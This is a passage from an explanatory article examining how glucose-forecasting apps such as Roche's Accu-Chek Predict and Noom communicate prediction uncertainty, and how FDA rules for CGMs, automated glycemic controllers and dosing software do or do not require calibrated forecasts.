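| Predict app, glucose graph | 2 hours | A dotted line inside a widening range |
| Predict app, low warning | 30 minutes | A notification and a card on the home screen |
| Predict app, night warning | 7 hours | One of three risk levels |
| Dexcom G6 | 20 minutes | An alert when predicted glucose is 55 mg/dL or lower |
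| Noom, meal forecast | After a meal | "Stable", "Elevated" or "Spike" |

A silent alarm doesn't mean that a serious low is unlikely, because the alarm doesn't show how close a forecast came to triggering it. If a sensor's software predicts 60 mg/dL with a σ of 12, an alarm set at 55 stays silent even though the chance of a reading below 55 is about 34%.

The weight-loss company Noom labels a predicted rise of less than 77 mg/dL "Stable" and a rise of 122 or more "Spike". A predicted rise of 75 with a σ of 20 would be labeled "Stable", but the actual rise would be 77 or more 46% of the time. The labels also ignore the starting level, so a rise of 76 from 130 mg/dL would be "Stable" even though it ends at 206, well above the usual upper limit of 180. Noom cautions users that the forecasts estimate how a person with a similar general profile might respond.

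#### Roche's Predict app

The Predict app from Accu-Chek, Roche's diabetes brand, comes closest of the products in the table to displaying a predicted variance. It shows a range that widens because accuracy falls with time, according to the manual for version 3.7. The manual doesn't give the share of readings that should fall inside the range, so a user can't tell whether it is a 50% band or a 95% band.

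According to the instructions, users should consider what to do about high or low glucose predicted within 45 minutes, and use later predictions only for information and preparation. The forecast doesn't account for anything the user eats, injects or does in the next two hours. Glatzer and colleagues give similar advice and include insulin dosing among the decisions that the forecast can inform. But rapid-acting insulin peaks at about 75 minutes, so a correction dose acts mostly after the first 45 minutes, when the instructions treat predictions as informational.

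The manual's advice on treatment changes is also hard to follow. Its contraindications advise patients to consult a professional before changing their therapy because of the displayed data. Yet when the risk of low glucose overnight is high, the app's recommendations include "Consider injecting fewer units of basal insulin at night". A patient who reads that at 11 pm is unlikely to reach a clinician before the dose is due.

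Accu-Chek's main app has a Therapy Mode, in which users may base treatment on the readings, and a Trend Mode, in which they should use the readings only as a general guide. The mode doesn't affect the predictions, so a user who looks only at the forecast could act on it when the sensor's readings aren't suitable for treatment decisions.

For the night warning, the app estimates the chance that glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL at any time in the next seven hours. That is more useful than a σ for each moment, because it answers the question a person has at bedtime. The app then reduces the probability to three levels:

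| Chance of a low overnight | Label | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Normal | Green |
| 30–60% | High | Yellow |
| Above 60% | Very high | Red |

A 2% risk and a 29% risk both appear as green, although the manual cautions that "even a normal risk is still a risk". Someone with a 25% risk every night would see green all week but have an 87% chance of a low on at least one night, if the nights were independent. Under the alarm rule that weighs missed lows against false alarms, a 30% threshold suits someone for whom a missed low is only about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

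Glatzer and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% for the 30-minute warning. The specificity means that the app gives no warning on 99% of the occasions when no low follows, not that a warning has a 99% chance of being correct. If lows followed 1% of its predictions, about half of the warnings would be false, because occasions without a low are far more common.

#### When the forecast disappears

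The Predict app needs an hour of uninterrupted CGM data before it can draw the graph, and it shows no forecast while glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It shortens the graph to 30 minutes when the separate low warning appears. If the graph's forecast doesn't reach a low within those 30 minutes, the app hides the forecast and shows only the warning.

Hiding the more reassuring forecast is cautious, but it also removes the sign that two predictions disagree, which might have prompted a fingerstick. A test that counts only the forecasts users saw could make the graph look too accurate, because it leaves out many occasions near 70 mg/dL.

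If the manual's list of exceptions is taken literally, the low warning stops working 20 minutes after the user last ate carbohydrate. Accu-Chek probably means that the warning pauses for those first 20 minutes, which is how the manual describes the night warning.

#### What clinicians receive

Accu-Chek also publishes a checklist for clinicians who train patients to use the app. It includes explaining how predictive features differ from ordinary CGM features. But the report that patients can export for a clinician covers only two weeks of past glucose levels and recurring patterns. It doesn't compare earlier forecasts with the readings that followed, so the clinician can't use it to check whether the predicted range has been reliable for that patient.

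Other software leaves the decision to the clinician. Vettoretti and colleagues describe Advisor Pro, which recommends changes to a patient's insulin settings but sends them to the patient only after a clinician approves them. This review protects the patient only if the clinician has grounds for rejecting a bad recommendation, and a confidence figure averaged over thousands of other patients provides few.

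### What US device rules require

Vettoretti and colleagues report that since 2015 regulators have approved some CGMs for treatment decisions such as insulin dosing. That approval covers the current reading, so a forecast made from the reading needs its own evidence.

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers sensors that can send readings to other devices, including insulin pumps. The manufacturer must compare the sensor with laboratory blood measurements throughout its range and its period of wear. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share within 15 mg/dL of the blood value must be at least 85%. If 88% of the readings are that close, a study with 400 independent readings passes, with a bound of about 85.3%, while one with 100 fails, with a bound of about 82.7%.

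The rule also limits rare, dangerous errors. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, no matching blood value may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. No more than 1% of readings may indicate that glucose is rising by over 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2. The label must report accuracy in five glucose ranges, separately for each intended population and each place on the body where the sensor is worn. It must also report the rates of correct, false and missed alerts.

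All of this concerns measurements and alerts. Prediction intervals don't appear in the rule, and its "confidence bound" describes how precisely a study measured the sensor's accuracy, not the confidence of any individual reading.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates doses and commands a pump. It requires clinical data from the people and situations the device is meant for, and a study showing that intended users can operate it safely. The controller may normally take glucose readings only from sensors that meet the integrated CGM rule. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence shows it is safe for them, and must report how often severe lows and other serious events occurred in the clinical study. The FDA can also require the company to collect data after the product goes on sale.

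This rule also applies to some forecasts. In a clearance letter for a November 2025 submission, the FDA placed SmartGuard's Predictive Low Glucose Technology in the same category as other automated dosing software.

Neither rule requires evidence that a forecast's stated uncertainty is calibrated. For a controller, a clinical study is in some ways a better test, because it includes the effect of the doses the software chooses. A well-calibrated σ doesn't guarantee that a controller will pass, and other safeguards could make up for a poor one. But a study may include few of the situations where σ matters most, such as illness or a fall in glucose after exercise.

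The controller rule comes closest to requiring calibration, though only indirectly. It requires the manufacturer to show that it has validated every measure for controlling a hazard. A safety filter that widens its margins when σ grows seems to be such a measure, and the FDA could reasonably ask for evidence that σ grows when it should. The rule leaves much of this to the agency's judgement, so the FDA might ask for that evidence in one review and not in another.

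US requirements for showing a person a forecast on a phone differ from those for a pump. The rule for secondary CGM displays, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the label to state that "Dosing decisions should not be made based on this device". The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) created a separate category, with its own special controls, for software that recommends changes to insulin treatment. The European Union has its own device and AI laws, so a product sold there need not have met any of these US requirements.

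The sensor rule could serve as a model for testing forecasts. It groups readings below 70 mg/dL by what the sensor displayed, just as a fair test of a forecast groups results by what the model predicted. For example, a regulator could require that the lower confidence bound on the coverage of a 90% band exceed 85% for all forecasts below 80 mg/dL. The test would also need to account for correlation between readings and limit the width of the band, because a band from 40 to 400 mg/dL would pass easily.

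### The facts a user needs beside the figure

A developer could put most of what a user needs on one screen. The entries below are invented for a 90% band:

| Fact | Example of a useful entry |
|---|---|
| Tested population | 240 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 18 to 70, none of them in the training data |
| Horizon | These figures apply to 30 minutes ahead |
| Coverage | 90% of readings overall, but 78% when glucose was below 80 mg/dL at the time of the forecast |
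| Sensor | Tested with one sensor model, against its own readings and not blood glucose |
| Withheld | No forecast below 70 mg/dL or in the first hour after a gap, 7% of the time in total |

The parents of a ten-year-old could see from the first entry that the figure doesn't apply to their child. The coverage entry would matter most to someone about to drive with a glucose of 78, because more than one reading in five falls outside the band in that situation. It should also include the number of readings that fell below the band, because those could leave the driver with an unexpected low.

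The Predict manual supplies some of these facts. It restricts the app to adults with diabetes and to one sensor, and it lists how far ahead each feature predicts and when forecasts are unavailable. It doesn't describe the people Roche tested the app on or give the coverage of the range, overall or near 70 mg/dL. For performance data, Glatzer and colleagues refer readers to separate journal articles, which few users are likely to read before deciding whether to eat.
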